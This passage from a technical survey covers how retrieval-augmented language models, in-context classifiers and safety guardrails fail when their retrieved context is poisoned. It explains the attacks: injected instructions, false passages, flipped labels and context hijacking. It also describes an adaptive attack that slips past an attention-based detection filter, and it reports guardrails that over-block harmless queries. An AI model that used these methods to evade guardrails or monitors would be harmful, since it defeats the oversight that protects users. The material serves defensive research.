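The experiment closest to a yes/no verdict is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4.1 whether medical treatments work, using 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health. They gave it ten text segments, either eight helpful and two adversarial or the reverse. The adversarial documents ranged from rewritten versions of real misleading pages to "Liar" documents, which a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

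With eight helpful segments, GPT-4.1 was almost always right. In a separate test, it read one helpful document and one misleading one. The table shows results for the Liar documents on the general-health questions when the user's wording leaned towards the correct answer.

| Liar share of the context | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 100% |
| 1 of 2 | 39% or 45%, depending on order |
| 8 of 10 | 4% |
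| 1 of 1 | 2% |

This looks much like a median. In the ten-segment prompts, a minority of two segments has no effect, an even split leaves the outcome uncertain, and a majority of eight determines it nearly every time. The majority segments always came first in these prompts, which might have helped them, but order made only a small difference in the two-document test.

The COVID-19 questions in the same study are an exception to this pattern. GPT-4.1 still answered 94% of them correctly when eight of the ten segments came from rewritten misleading pages, again for users who leaned towards the right answer. A median of those ten segments would have failed. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard against COVID-19 misinformation. If so, the model's training acts like extra honest evidence on some subjects but not on others.

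The results with two adversarial segments out of ten are also less reassuring than they seem, because the adversarial documents supported the wrong answer but, unlike an update story, weren't designed to discredit the other eight. ToxicRAG usually succeeded on MS MARCO with about one document in five. A model that reads all the passages in one prompt therefore has no fixed breakdown point. It can behave like a median when passages only contradict one another, and like a mean when one passage gives it a reason to disregard the rest.

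### False content and instructions

Unlike a false claim, an injected instruction can succeed without outweighing the honest passages. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of attack directly, using the test setup of Xiang and colleagues. One of ten passages, at a random position, was poisoned with either an instruction or a false claim in the style of PoisonedRAG. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news, and its multiple-choice version resembles a classifier's task. The table gives attack success rates in percent for systems with no defence.

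| Model | Attack | RealtimeQA | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction | 88.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | False content | 17.2 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | 26.6 | 31.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | False content | 23.4 | 30.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 33.4 | 19.6 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | False content | 26.6 | 25.0 | 5.2 |

On NQ, one false passage in ten rarely succeeded, while one instruction succeeded on a quarter to three quarters of the questions. The difference was smaller on RealtimeQA, except for Llama 2. On the multiple-choice questions, one false passage in ten succeeded against GPT-4o about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than an instruction did.

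Results on old 7-billion-parameter models don't reliably predict how other models behave. On RealtimeQA, Llama 2 obeyed the instruction 88% of the time, while GPT-4o obeyed it 33% of the time. Age and size don't explain all of the variation, since Mistral 7B resisted instructions better than GPT-4o on two of the three tests. Even GPT-4o's rate is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and developers have since worked on training models to ignore commands in retrieved text. An operator would have to measure the rate on the deployed model.

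Newer models have shown less improvement against false content. GPT-4o was more susceptible to it than Llama 2 on the open RealtimeQA questions. Amirshahi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B with a single document and neutrally worded questions about general health. Without a document, both answered 82% correctly. With one Liar document, GPT-5 fell to 2.6% and Llama 3 8B to 0.4%. On COVID-19 questions, GPT-5 scored 31% and Llama 3 8B scored 19%.

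This difference may well persist. A model can learn that commands in retrieved text are never legitimate, since it doesn't need them to answer the question, but it can't learn to ignore the claims there because its task is to use them.

### Traces in attention

If one passage in ten controls the answer, the answer must depend on it far more than on the other nine. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a defender can detect this dependence in the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each generated word draws on each earlier word.

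Their score works as follows. Let A[i, j] be the attention from word i of the response to word j of the prompt, averaged over all the model's layers. (Models in fact work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The score of a passage z is

Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j],

where i runs over the response and j over the α words of z that receive the most attention. In the tests, α was 5, 10 or the whole passage. Dividing by the total for all passages turns each score into a percentage.

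If ten passages were equally influential, each would score 10%, and the variance of the scores would be zero. If a planted passage scored 50% and the other nine shared the rest equally, the variance would be about 178. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage, recomputes the scores and checks again. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the operator believes an attacker could have planted, which was one in ten in the main tests.

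Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2, one standard deviation above the average for clean contexts. A passage could receive 24% of the attention, almost three times as much as each of the other passages, and still stay below the threshold.

To test the underlying claim, they gave a detector two contexts for the same question, one clean and one poisoned, and had it pick the one with the higher variance as the poisoned one. It was right 83% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The average covers only successful attacks, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 99% depending on the model, dataset, attack and α.

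The filter reduced the success of both attacks. Across the three models, the average success rate fell from 36% to 6% on RealtimeQA, from 33% to 10% on its multiple-choice version and from 25% to 5% on NQ. The filter worked for GPT-4o, whose attention weights aren't public, because Mistral 7B read the same passages and supplied the scores. GPT-4o then answered from the passages that remained.

Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points on average. Some loss is likely, because a clean passage can also dominate the answer. If only one of ten passages contains the needed fact, a good answer should depend heavily on that passage, and the filter may delete it. The method is best suited to questions that many retrieved passages answer.

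An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to evade it. Choudhary and colleagues built an adaptive attack that repeatedly revised a planted passage to keep the false answer likely while reducing the variance in attention. Against the filter, it succeeded on 22% of questions on average and on up to 35%. A passage can therefore strongly influence the answer without standing out enough in the attention weights for the filter to detect it.

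The attack needed access to the model and to the honest passages, and in the slowest setting it took over five hours of computing per question. The researchers tried it on only 20 questions per dataset and favoured ones where an earlier attack had already worked, so the 35% represents seven relatively easy targets. But they stopped each search after at most 100 steps, and a longer search might defeat the filter more often.

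## Classifiers that learn from labelled examples in the prompt

Some classifiers retrieve labelled examples instead of passages about the subject. A moderation system might fetch the ten past posts most similar to a new one, each with the label a moderator gave it, and put them in the prompt before the new post. The language model then uses these examples to choose a label for the new post. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from its context, without any change to its weights. Class-RAG, a moderation classifier covered in the next section, works this way, as do tabular foundation models, which classify a row of data after reading other rows with their labels.

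*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) describes an attacker who alters part of the data from which a classifier retrieves its examples. The attacker may change an example's content, its label or both. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes the simplest case, in which the attacker relabels malicious rows as benign without changing the rest of each row.

Researchers have proved more about this setting than about retrieved passages. The examples can be lists of numbers with a known correct answer, and if the transformer is simple enough, its output can be written as a short formula.

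### One altered example

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues studied a transformer that learns from M labelled examples in its prompt. Example i has d numerical features, xᵢ, and a label, yᵢ = w · xᵢ. The weights w are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the label of a new item, the query x_q. The model has one attention layer and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to one.

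Earlier research had established what this model computes after training on many such prompts:

ŷ = (1/M) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_q),

where W is a matrix that training determines. This amounts to one step of gradient descent: start with all weights at zero, move them once in the direction that reduces the error on the examples, and predict with the result. The output is an average with one term per example, and nothing limits the size of a term.

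The proof that one example can control the output follows from the formula. Suppose the attacker replaces one example with (x_a, y_a) and wants the output b. If S is the sum of the other M − 1 terms, the attacker needs

y_a = (M·b − S) / (x_a · W x_q).

This equation has a solution unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the features are random. The attacker can therefore use ordinary features and choose only the label. Anwar and colleagues prove that the attacker can also use any nonzero label and choose only the features. Both results hold at every stage of training.

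Suppose there are ten examples, each with a single feature of 1 or −1, and let W = 1 and w = 2. Each label is then twice its feature, so every term yᵢxᵢ equals 2. For a query of 1, the model correctly predicts 2. An attacker who wants an output of −5 can take an example with feature 1 and change its label to 10 × (−5) − 18 = −68, which makes the output (18 − 68)/10 = −5. Keeping the label at 2 and changing the feature to −34 has the same effect. If the system reports a violation whenever the output is positive, this one altered example flips the verdict. The median of the ten terms is still 2, but the output depends on their mean, so the breakdown point is 1/10, or 1/n for n examples.

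A real moderation system wouldn't accept a label of −68. Suppose every label must be 2 or −2 and every feature must lie between −1 and 1. The sum of the terms starts at 20, and each altered example lowers it by at most 4. The attacker must then alter five of the ten examples to bring the output down to zero, where the system no longer reports a violation. The figure of 1/n therefore depends on unlimited labels or features.

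Limiting the size of examples helps less when there are many features. Randomly drawn examples mostly point in directions unrelated to the query, so their contributions to the prediction largely cancel out. An altered example of ordinary size that points in exactly the query's direction contributes about as much as d ordinary ones, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 40 examples, roughly two such altered examples would be enough to reverse the sign of a typical prediction. A retriever that looks for examples similar to the query would favour these altered examples.

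### GPT-2-style models and adversarial training

Anwar and colleagues also trained full eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on this task, using 20 features and 40 examples per prompt. No simple formula describes these models, so the researchers used the models' gradients to search for harmful alterations. Altering the features of one of the 40 examples was enough to bring the output close to a value the attacker chose. Attacks that altered only labels generally had to change several examples to do this.

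The alterations calculated from the formula also disturbed the GPT-2-style models' predictions but didn't produce the chosen value, so these larger models evidently compute something other than one gradient step. Attacks transferred poorly between large models that differed only in their random starting weights, so an attacker may need access to the deployed model.

Adversarial training made the models more robust in tests, but it did not provide a proven guarantee. The researchers trained models on prompts with K altered examples, then tested them against attacks that altered more than K. Training with three altered examples gave significant protection against seven, or 17.5% of the prompt. Models trained on altered prompts throughout did about as well as models that saw them only in a final phase with a fifth as many steps. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed after training against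 altered features, but fell moderately after training against altered labels.

A fixed number of altered examples did less harm in longer prompts, but a fixed share did about the same harm at every length. For retrieved passages, however, Su and colleagues suspected that the number matters more than the share. The difference may arise because each honest example here gives the model information about w, whereas many honest passages don't address the question at all.

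### Correct examples that mislead

An attacker may not need any false labels. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but repeating a true sentence before the prompt, saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, can change the answer to "basketball". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this effect, called context hijacking, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. The small, 12-layer version of GPT-2 switched after two copies of the sentence, the 24-layer version after eight, and the 36-layer version after eleven.

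In the moderation system, an attacker could submit many harmless posts that closely resemble a planned harmful one. Moderators would correctly label them "no violation", and the retriever would fetch them as the nearest examples when the attacker posted the harmful one. Checking the labels for errors wouldn't reveal the attack.

Li and colleagues model this as classification where the correct label is the sign of w · x, so the boundary between the two labels is where w · x = 0. Suppose w = (1, 0) and the query is (0.5, 2), which has a positive label. The nearby point (−0.001, 2) is just across the boundary, so its correct label is negative. The prompt in their analysis consists of N copies of such a point, moved onto the boundary to simplify the mathematics.

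A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent. In this version, the steps start from weights that represent what the model memorised in training, rather than from zero. These weights usually give the right answer before the model has read any examples. The hijacking examples then move the weights away from that answer.

The size of the pull is easy to calculate. Let u be the current output on the hijacking example x and y its label. With step size α, each step multiplies the gap u − y by 1 − αN‖x‖². The squared length ‖x‖² is about d, and Li and colleagues prove that the best step size for a trained model is roughly 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in each training prompt. After L steps, the remaining fraction of the gap is therefore about

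(1 − Nd/(nL))^L,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The more of the gap remains, the more of the memorised answer survives. Their upper bound on the error rate has the form c₁ − c₂ times this fraction, so it rises with the number of hijacking examples and falls with depth and with the length of the training prompts.

The benefit of depth levels off quickly. If Nd/n = 0.5 and the hidden constant is 1, the remaining fraction is 50% with one layer, 56% with two and 60% with eight, and it cannot exceed 61% at any depth. In experiments with trained linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate for random guessing, as the number of hijacking examples grew. It fell more slowly in deeper models and in those trained on longer prompts.

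Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. Their attacker searched for the most harmful alteration for each model, while Li and colleagues' attacker repeated one fixed example, so both results can be right. Comparing the GPT-2 versions doesn't show whether depth helps, because the deeper ones also have wider layers.

The theorem also doesn't give a breakdown point in terms of k'/k, because the hijacking examples are the entire prompt and compete only with the model's memory. In a retrieval system they would also compete with honest examples.

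### A bound that grows with model capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived a bound under which larger models tolerate more interference. The examples again come from a linear rule with hidden weights, but the adversary has a different power. It changes the distribution from which the hidden weights come, and the examples in each prompt then follow the new weights honestly. The size of the change, ρ, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the old distribution into the new one. The bound is

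worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where N is the number of examples and m is the dimension of an attention head, the length of the vectors it compares. For a fixed tolerable increase in error, the ρ that a model can withstand grows at least in proportion to √m. Doubling the tolerance would take a head dimension four times as large.

The derivation assumes a single layer of linear attention, normally distributed features and weights, and training that reaches the optimum. It also assumes that the model's sensitivity to the hidden weights shrinks as √(d/m), and the dependence on capacity comes from this assumption.

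The bound doesn't contradict the one-example theorem, because the bound's adversary never alters an individual example. The proof of the bound treats the trained model as ridge regression, which fits weights to the examples while penalising large weights. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so a single sufficiently extreme label can still move the output to any value.

The researchers also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters on a task closer to moderation, labelling text SAFE or UNSAFE after reading four or eight examples. They flipped some of the examples' labels and recorded the largest share they could flip with accuracy still above 70%, averaged over three runs. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

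| Model | Head dimension | Tolerated share, 4 examples | Tolerated share, 8 examples | Accuracy with no flips, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 1.5B | 128 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 97% |
| 3B | 128 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 100% |
| 7B | 128 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 98% |

These results support the bound only weakly. The 7B model tolerated less poisoning than the 3B model, and in two other families the larger model also did worse. The smallest Qwen model started closer to the 70% cut-off, which explains part of its lower score. The shares above one half are also puzzling, because the stated range of the tests ended at 0.5.

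Most of the Qwen models kept working until about half the labels were wrong, so they behaved more like a median than a mean. But the test didn't select the most damaging labels to flip, so it provides little evidence about the worst case.

### From linear models to language models

The linear results show that a model can learn accurately from examples and still be controlled by one of them. They don't predict the share of poisoned examples at which a deployed language model fails, because its labels come from a fixed list, its examples are text rather than arbitrary numbers, and it already knows something about most tasks. Zhang, Zhang and Liu found that flipped labels affected the 0.5B Qwen model's accuracy about 18 times as much on the safety task as on judging the sentiment of film reviews, where the model could rely on what it already knew.

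Direct attacks on language models can still greatly reduce their accuracy. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on six classification datasets with eight examples in the prompt. It compared randomly chosen examples, examples retrieved for their similarity to the item, and a hybrid called kNN-ICL that combines the language model's output with a vote among similar examples. The paper's attack success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The table gives averages over the six datasets, in percent, with the range for three retrievers.

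| | Random examples | Retrieved examples | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 80 | 81–83 | 80 |
| *Attack success rate* | | | |
| Labels swapped | 89 | 89–91 | 65 |
| Labels swapped, same number of each label | 60 | 53–56 | 61 |
| Wording of examples changed | 24 | 28–31 | 77 |
| Half the example pool replaced with unrelated text | 4 | 5–6 | 6 |

On one dataset of film reviews, swapping the example labels cut a retrieval-based classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to about 0.1%. Random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so the classifier was following the false labels. This is partly in-context learning working as intended, since eight consistently mislabelled examples are good evidence for the opposite rule. In a small test on 100 items, students also did worse with swapped labels, getting 63% right against a baseline of 88%.

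Replacing half the pool with unrelated text did almost no harm. As with retrieved passages, the content of the bad material matters much more than its share of the total.

The experiment doesn't show how many labels an attacker has to swap, because the table combines results from attacks that swapped different numbers of labels. Each attack started with the most influential label and continued until the verdict flipped or the attack reached a limit. The attacker also changed examples that were already in the prompt, whereas someone who poisons a collection must first get the poisoned examples retrieved.

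The models are also old. Yu and colleagues tried attacks designed for one model on others of similar size, and most kinds of attack still succeeded 15% to 40% of the time. Success rates were about six percentage points lower on Llama 2 70B than on Llama 2 13B. Swapped labels were less effective against models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all deployed models now are.

### Counting votes among the same examples

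An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k labelled examples closest to the item and returns their most common label. No language model reads the examples, so each one counts only as one vote for its label.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this rule comes with a certificate. Let s_a be the winning label's votes and s_b the runner-up's. One poisoned example can at worst turn a vote for a into a vote for b, which reduces the margin by two. The verdict therefore can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

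⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (If the margin is even and the classifier breaks ties in favour of a, the limit is one higher.) With ten neighbours split 8–2, the verdict is safe against any two poisoned examples, so its breakdown point is at least 3/10. With a unanimous vote, it is safe against four.

The guarantee counts poisoned examples in the whole collection, not just those retrieved. A planted example can displace at most one neighbour, however well the attacker designed it to be retrieved, so an operator doesn't need to measure how often planted examples reach the top k. The guarantee also covers context hijacking, because it holds whether or not the planted labels are true. But it assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the encoder that measures similarity.

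A vote among ten neighbours can never be certified against more than four or five poisoned examples, even in a collection of millions. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in their main tests on images. Using more neighbours allows larger voting margins, but it also brings in less similar examples and lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Language models don't necessarily gain from extra examples in the same way. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that adding examples could make a model more vulnerable to changes in the examples' wording.

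Jia and colleagues also studied a variant in which every example within a fixed distance votes. This variant allows a stronger guarantee when items are checked as a group. An attacker with three poisoned examples might be able to flip either of two verdicts but not both, and checking each item separately would treat both verdicts as vulnerable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, checking items together raised certified accuracy by 15.1% when the attacker could poison 1,000 examples.

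The verdict may still be safe when the certificate fails, because the formula assumes the worst possible change in votes. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a method that also searches for an actual set of changes that flips the verdict. In most of the test cases, the method established either that the verdict was safe or that it could be flipped.

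The certificate doesn't carry over to kNN-ICL, even though that system also counts neighbours. The language model's output has 80% of the weight in the system's verdict. The system also measures similarity by comparing the model's outputs on prompts that contain examples. Changing one of those examples can alter the item's distance to every stored example, and so change several votes. This may be why changes in wording, which can't affect a simple count of labels, cut the system's accuracy by 77%.

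## Guardrails and security monitors that read retrieved documents

A guardrail is a classifier that judges whether a user's request to another model (an input guardrail) or that model's response (an output guardrail) is safe. In a RAG system, the prompt that a guardrail checks may include passages retrieved for the answering model. Other guardrails run their own searches, usually for past cases similar to the one they are checking. Monitors of AI agents can also be influenced by text they read.

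Passages in a prompt may come from the open web, while the operator normally controls a library of past cases. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to write to the library, but each entry can include a label as well as text.

### Guardrails that look up past cases

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation classifier developed at Meta. Its library contains prompts labelled safe or unsafe, each with a short explanation. For a new prompt, the retriever fetches the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe examples. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B then reads all four and estimates the probability that the new prompt is unsafe.

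Moderators can change the verdicts within minutes or hours by editing the library, while retraining a model takes days or weeks. On a dataset unlike the training data, adding 1,691 examples to the library raised the classifier's score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect. Anyone else who could edit the library could change the verdicts in the same way.

To check that the classifier follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. Because all four examples given to the classifier had false labels, the test doesn't show what effect one or two false labels would have.

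The fixed mix of examples also limits an attacker who can add only entries labelled "safe". These entries compete only with one another, so they can fill at most two of the four places. By contrast, *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) proposes retrieving only the most relevant past case for each image, so a planted case that ranks first becomes the entire context.

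*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CaseLaw, a system that replaces the language model's verdict with a vote among retrieved cases. It retrieves the 16 cases most similar to the new post from a library of 40,000. Each case votes for its own label if the post meets that case's similarity threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. The cases are public posts from the social network RedNotes, labeled by expert moderators, so a user can write a case's text but can't choose its label. The same is true of the context hijacking attack on the moderation system above.

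The certificate for nearest-neighbour votes also applies to this rule if the margin counts only the qualifying cases, so no seven planted cases can overturn a 16–0 verdict. This assumes an exact search, but CaseLaw uses a faster approximate one, in which a new case might also affect which other cases the search finds. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote and advise operators to keep the cases distinct.

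In *RAR*, Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) use the main knowledge base as a guardrail. The operator adds flagged decoy documents that resemble harmful requests. If a user's question retrieves enough of them, the system rejects it before the language model reads it. This method blocked 88.8% of the unsafe test questions, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals. But it let through only 73.0% of the safe ones, compared with 93.3% for Claude.

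This rejection rule has the same asymmetry as the three-of-ten moderation rule described earlier. Suppose the system rejects a question when at least N of the k retrieved documents are flagged. To block a question that would otherwise retrieve no flagged documents, an attacker must plant N flagged ones. To get a question accepted when it would otherwise retrieve only flagged documents, the attacker must plant k − N + 1 unflagged ones. The two numbers add up to k + 1, so raising N makes blocking harder and getting a question accepted easier.

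| Flags needed to reject, with k = 5 | Planted documents to block an innocent question | Planted documents to clear a harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Anyone who can add ordinary documents to the index could try to get a harmful question cleared, because the flagged decoys are in the same index and the ordinary documents only need to rank above them. Getting an innocent question blocked requires flagged documents, which only the operator should be able to create.

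### Verdicts that change without an attack

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless passages in a prompt change a guardrail's verdict. They used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta trained for moderation, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guardrails. For each of 6,795 harmful queries, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia. Each guardrail judged the query alone and then together with the passages. The flip rate is

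FR = (items whose verdict differs between the two contexts) / (all items).

In a test of output guardrails, eight language models wrote 54,179 responses. Each guardrail judged every response twice, once with the retrieved passages in the user's prompt and once without them.

| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
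| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from 150 flips the researchers checked by hand. As an input guardrail, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the queries, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong. The harmless passages therefore made it miss more than 20 of every 100 harmful queries it had caught before. As an output guardrail, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so a model's stability in one role doesn't predict its stability in the other.

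A single passage produced most of the effect. For gpt-oss-20B, the least stable output guardrail, the flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. For the other output guardrails, extra passages added only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The passages' relevance also had a modest effect. Random Wikipedia passages caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones for four of the five output guardrails, but more for Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail. Replacing the keyword-based retriever with Contriever generally reduced the flip rates, but many flips remained.

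The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". She et al. also tested 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks that test whether guardrails block too much. Input guardrails changed their verdicts on about 14% of these queries, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a complicated context makes them uncertain.

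Neither more reasoning effort nor an instruction to ignore retrieved passages helped much. More reasoning effort reduced gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points as an input guardrail and 1.5 points as an output guardrail. The smaller gpt-oss model often reached its length limit before giving a verdict. The instruction reduced flips for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. But for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

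Longer contexts can weaken guardrails much more. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on safe and unsafe texts inserted into harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the unsafe text instead, the drop was only 18 points, so dilution by harmless text explains most of the loss.

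These results seem to conflict with those of She and colleagues, who found that extra passages had a small effect. The conflict is partly explained by the flip rate, which includes changes in both directions. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten, so the harm grew faster than the flip rate. The Wikipedia text in *LongGuard* was also far longer than ten passages.

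Chen, Wu and Hu reduced the problem by splitting long inputs into pieces, judging each piece separately and labeling the whole input unsafe if any piece was. With settings adjusted to the length of the input, this raised the average score of six guardrails by 22 points across five benchmarks. Harmless passages can no longer outweigh a harmful piece. But a single planted passage that the guardrail classifies as unsafe is enough to block a harmless prompt, so the breakdown point for false alarms is 1/k when k passages are judged separately.

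### Counting adversarial flips from a clean baseline

A breakdown point requires a stable clean verdict as a reference. If the reference is the verdict on the query alone, the breakdown point is zero for about one in nine of the harmful queries, because their verdicts flipped without any planted passages. The verdict with clean retrieved passages is a better reference, since this is what the attacker wants to change. Even then, a planted passage may displace a harmless one, which might change the verdict whatever the planted passage contains.

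Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a protocol for question answering that also suits verdicts. They record four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned passages with the defence off and on. A wrong answer counts as a success for the attack only if the model didn't already give that answer with clean passages. Testing the defence on clean passages also matters, because TrustRAG increased the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by 12 on 100 HotpotQA questions with no poison. Some of these responses may mention the answer only to reject it, but a classifier that returns a single label avoids this ambiguity.

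For a guardrail, an operator can add a control that replaces the planted passage with a harmless one. The following invented results are for 1,000 harmful posts, each judged in four contexts.

| Context | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 900 | 100 |
| Ten clean passages | 850 | 150 |
| Nine clean passages and one harmless substitute | 820 | 180 |
| Nine clean passages and one planted passage | 600 | 400 |

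Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so the operator must compare verdicts post by post to count them. Suppose the clean passages made the guardrail miss 80 posts it had caught without them and catch 30 it had missed. The number caught fell by only 50, but the flip rate at zero poison is 110/1,000, or 11%.

The guardrail missed 40% of the posts under attack, but this overstates the attack's success because the guardrail also missed 15% with clean passages. Suppose that, when the attacker planted a passage, the guardrail missed 270 of the 850 posts it had caught with clean passages and caught 20 it had missed. The rate of newly induced misses is 270/850, or 31.8%. If a harmless substitute passage caused the guardrail to miss 50 of the same 850 posts, the baseline rate is 5.9%, so the planted content accounts for about 26 percentage points.

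Repeated runs on the same context can also give different results. Lu and colleagues asked three general-purpose models to summarise each post five times for CaseLaw's search. The top five retrieved cases changed between runs for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. They did not change with CaseLaw's own trained summariser. An operator should therefore repeat the clean test and report unstable items separately, because a breakdown point is not meaningful for an item whose verdict already varies without poisoning.

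A flip can correct an earlier mistake. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses a similar flip measure to test whether safety judges respond to short explanations of regional or recent terms. A judge that misunderstood a term may need to change its verdict after reading the explanation, so a report should compare flips with the correct labels where available.

### Intrusion detection and threat intelligence

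*Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) describes a security monitor for the internet of things (connected devices such as cameras and sensors). Its language model reads similar labelled examples before classifying network traffic. For one type of attack, a correct example was among the top three retrieved for only 162 of 324 test items, and the model recognised 24% of those attacks. A poisoning test on such a system would have to separate these existing errors from the ones caused by poisoning.

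*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) tests a different design, in which retrieved text affects the advice but not the detection of attacks. A conventional classifier first identifies an attack from traffic data. The system then retrieves a description of that attack, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking explains the traffic and recommends countermeasures.

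The researchers replaced the attack descriptions in the knowledge base with subtly reworded versions. They and a group of model judges scored the responses out of ten.

| Traffic dataset | Scored by | Clean descriptions | Poisoned descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Model judges | 9.85 | 9.23 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 |
| CICIoT2023 | Model judges | 9.69 | 8.62 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 |

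The responses became less specific. After a port scan, for example, the model no longer recommended a tool designed to detect port scans. The attack couldn't flip the classifier's label, because the classifier never reads the descriptions. The rewording was meant to preserve the descriptions' meaning, so the small drop in quality is weak evidence of how worse attacks would affect the responses.

Threat-intelligence assistants are more exposed because they answer security analysts' questions from reports and public feeds, some of which outsiders can write to. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which the attacker publishes a blog post calling a new domain harmless, then uses the domain to spread malware. The assistant retrieved the post and reported that the domain was benign. One post was enough because no honest source had yet written about the domain.

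AuthRank, the researchers' defence, gives each document an authority score based on how many later documents build on it, counting authoritative documents more heavily. The score also depends on the document's age and author. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps those with the highest scores. With this defence, the assistant answered that it didn't know whether the domain was dangerous. The attacker may still benefit if the security team allows traffic to unknown domains.

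Jia, Ramesh and colleagues also planted ten false passages for each of five questions about known hacking groups. The defended assistant answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only poisoned passages. Five questions are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and the researchers assumed the attacker didn't know about the scoring. The scoring also penalises a genuine first report by an unknown author, which may be the only warning of a new threat.

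Ceraku (2026), in *RAG-H*, measured the poisoned share of the context directly. The collection contained 300 threat-intelligence documents, 90 of them (30%) poisoned, and the assistant read five per question. The median poisoned share of those five was about 60%, or three documents. A defence that also considered each document's credibility reduced the median to about 40%, or two documents.

Most of the retrieved texts in a typical context were now unpoisoned, but accuracy under attack fell more sharply with the defence than without it. The defended assistant often declined to answer or referred the question to an analyst, and the scoring counted both as errors. For the same reason, it was also less accurate than the undefended assistant on the clean collection. Referring doubtful questions to people can prevent a false verdict, but an attacker could exploit it to overload the analysts.

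## Fact-checkers that retrieve their evidence

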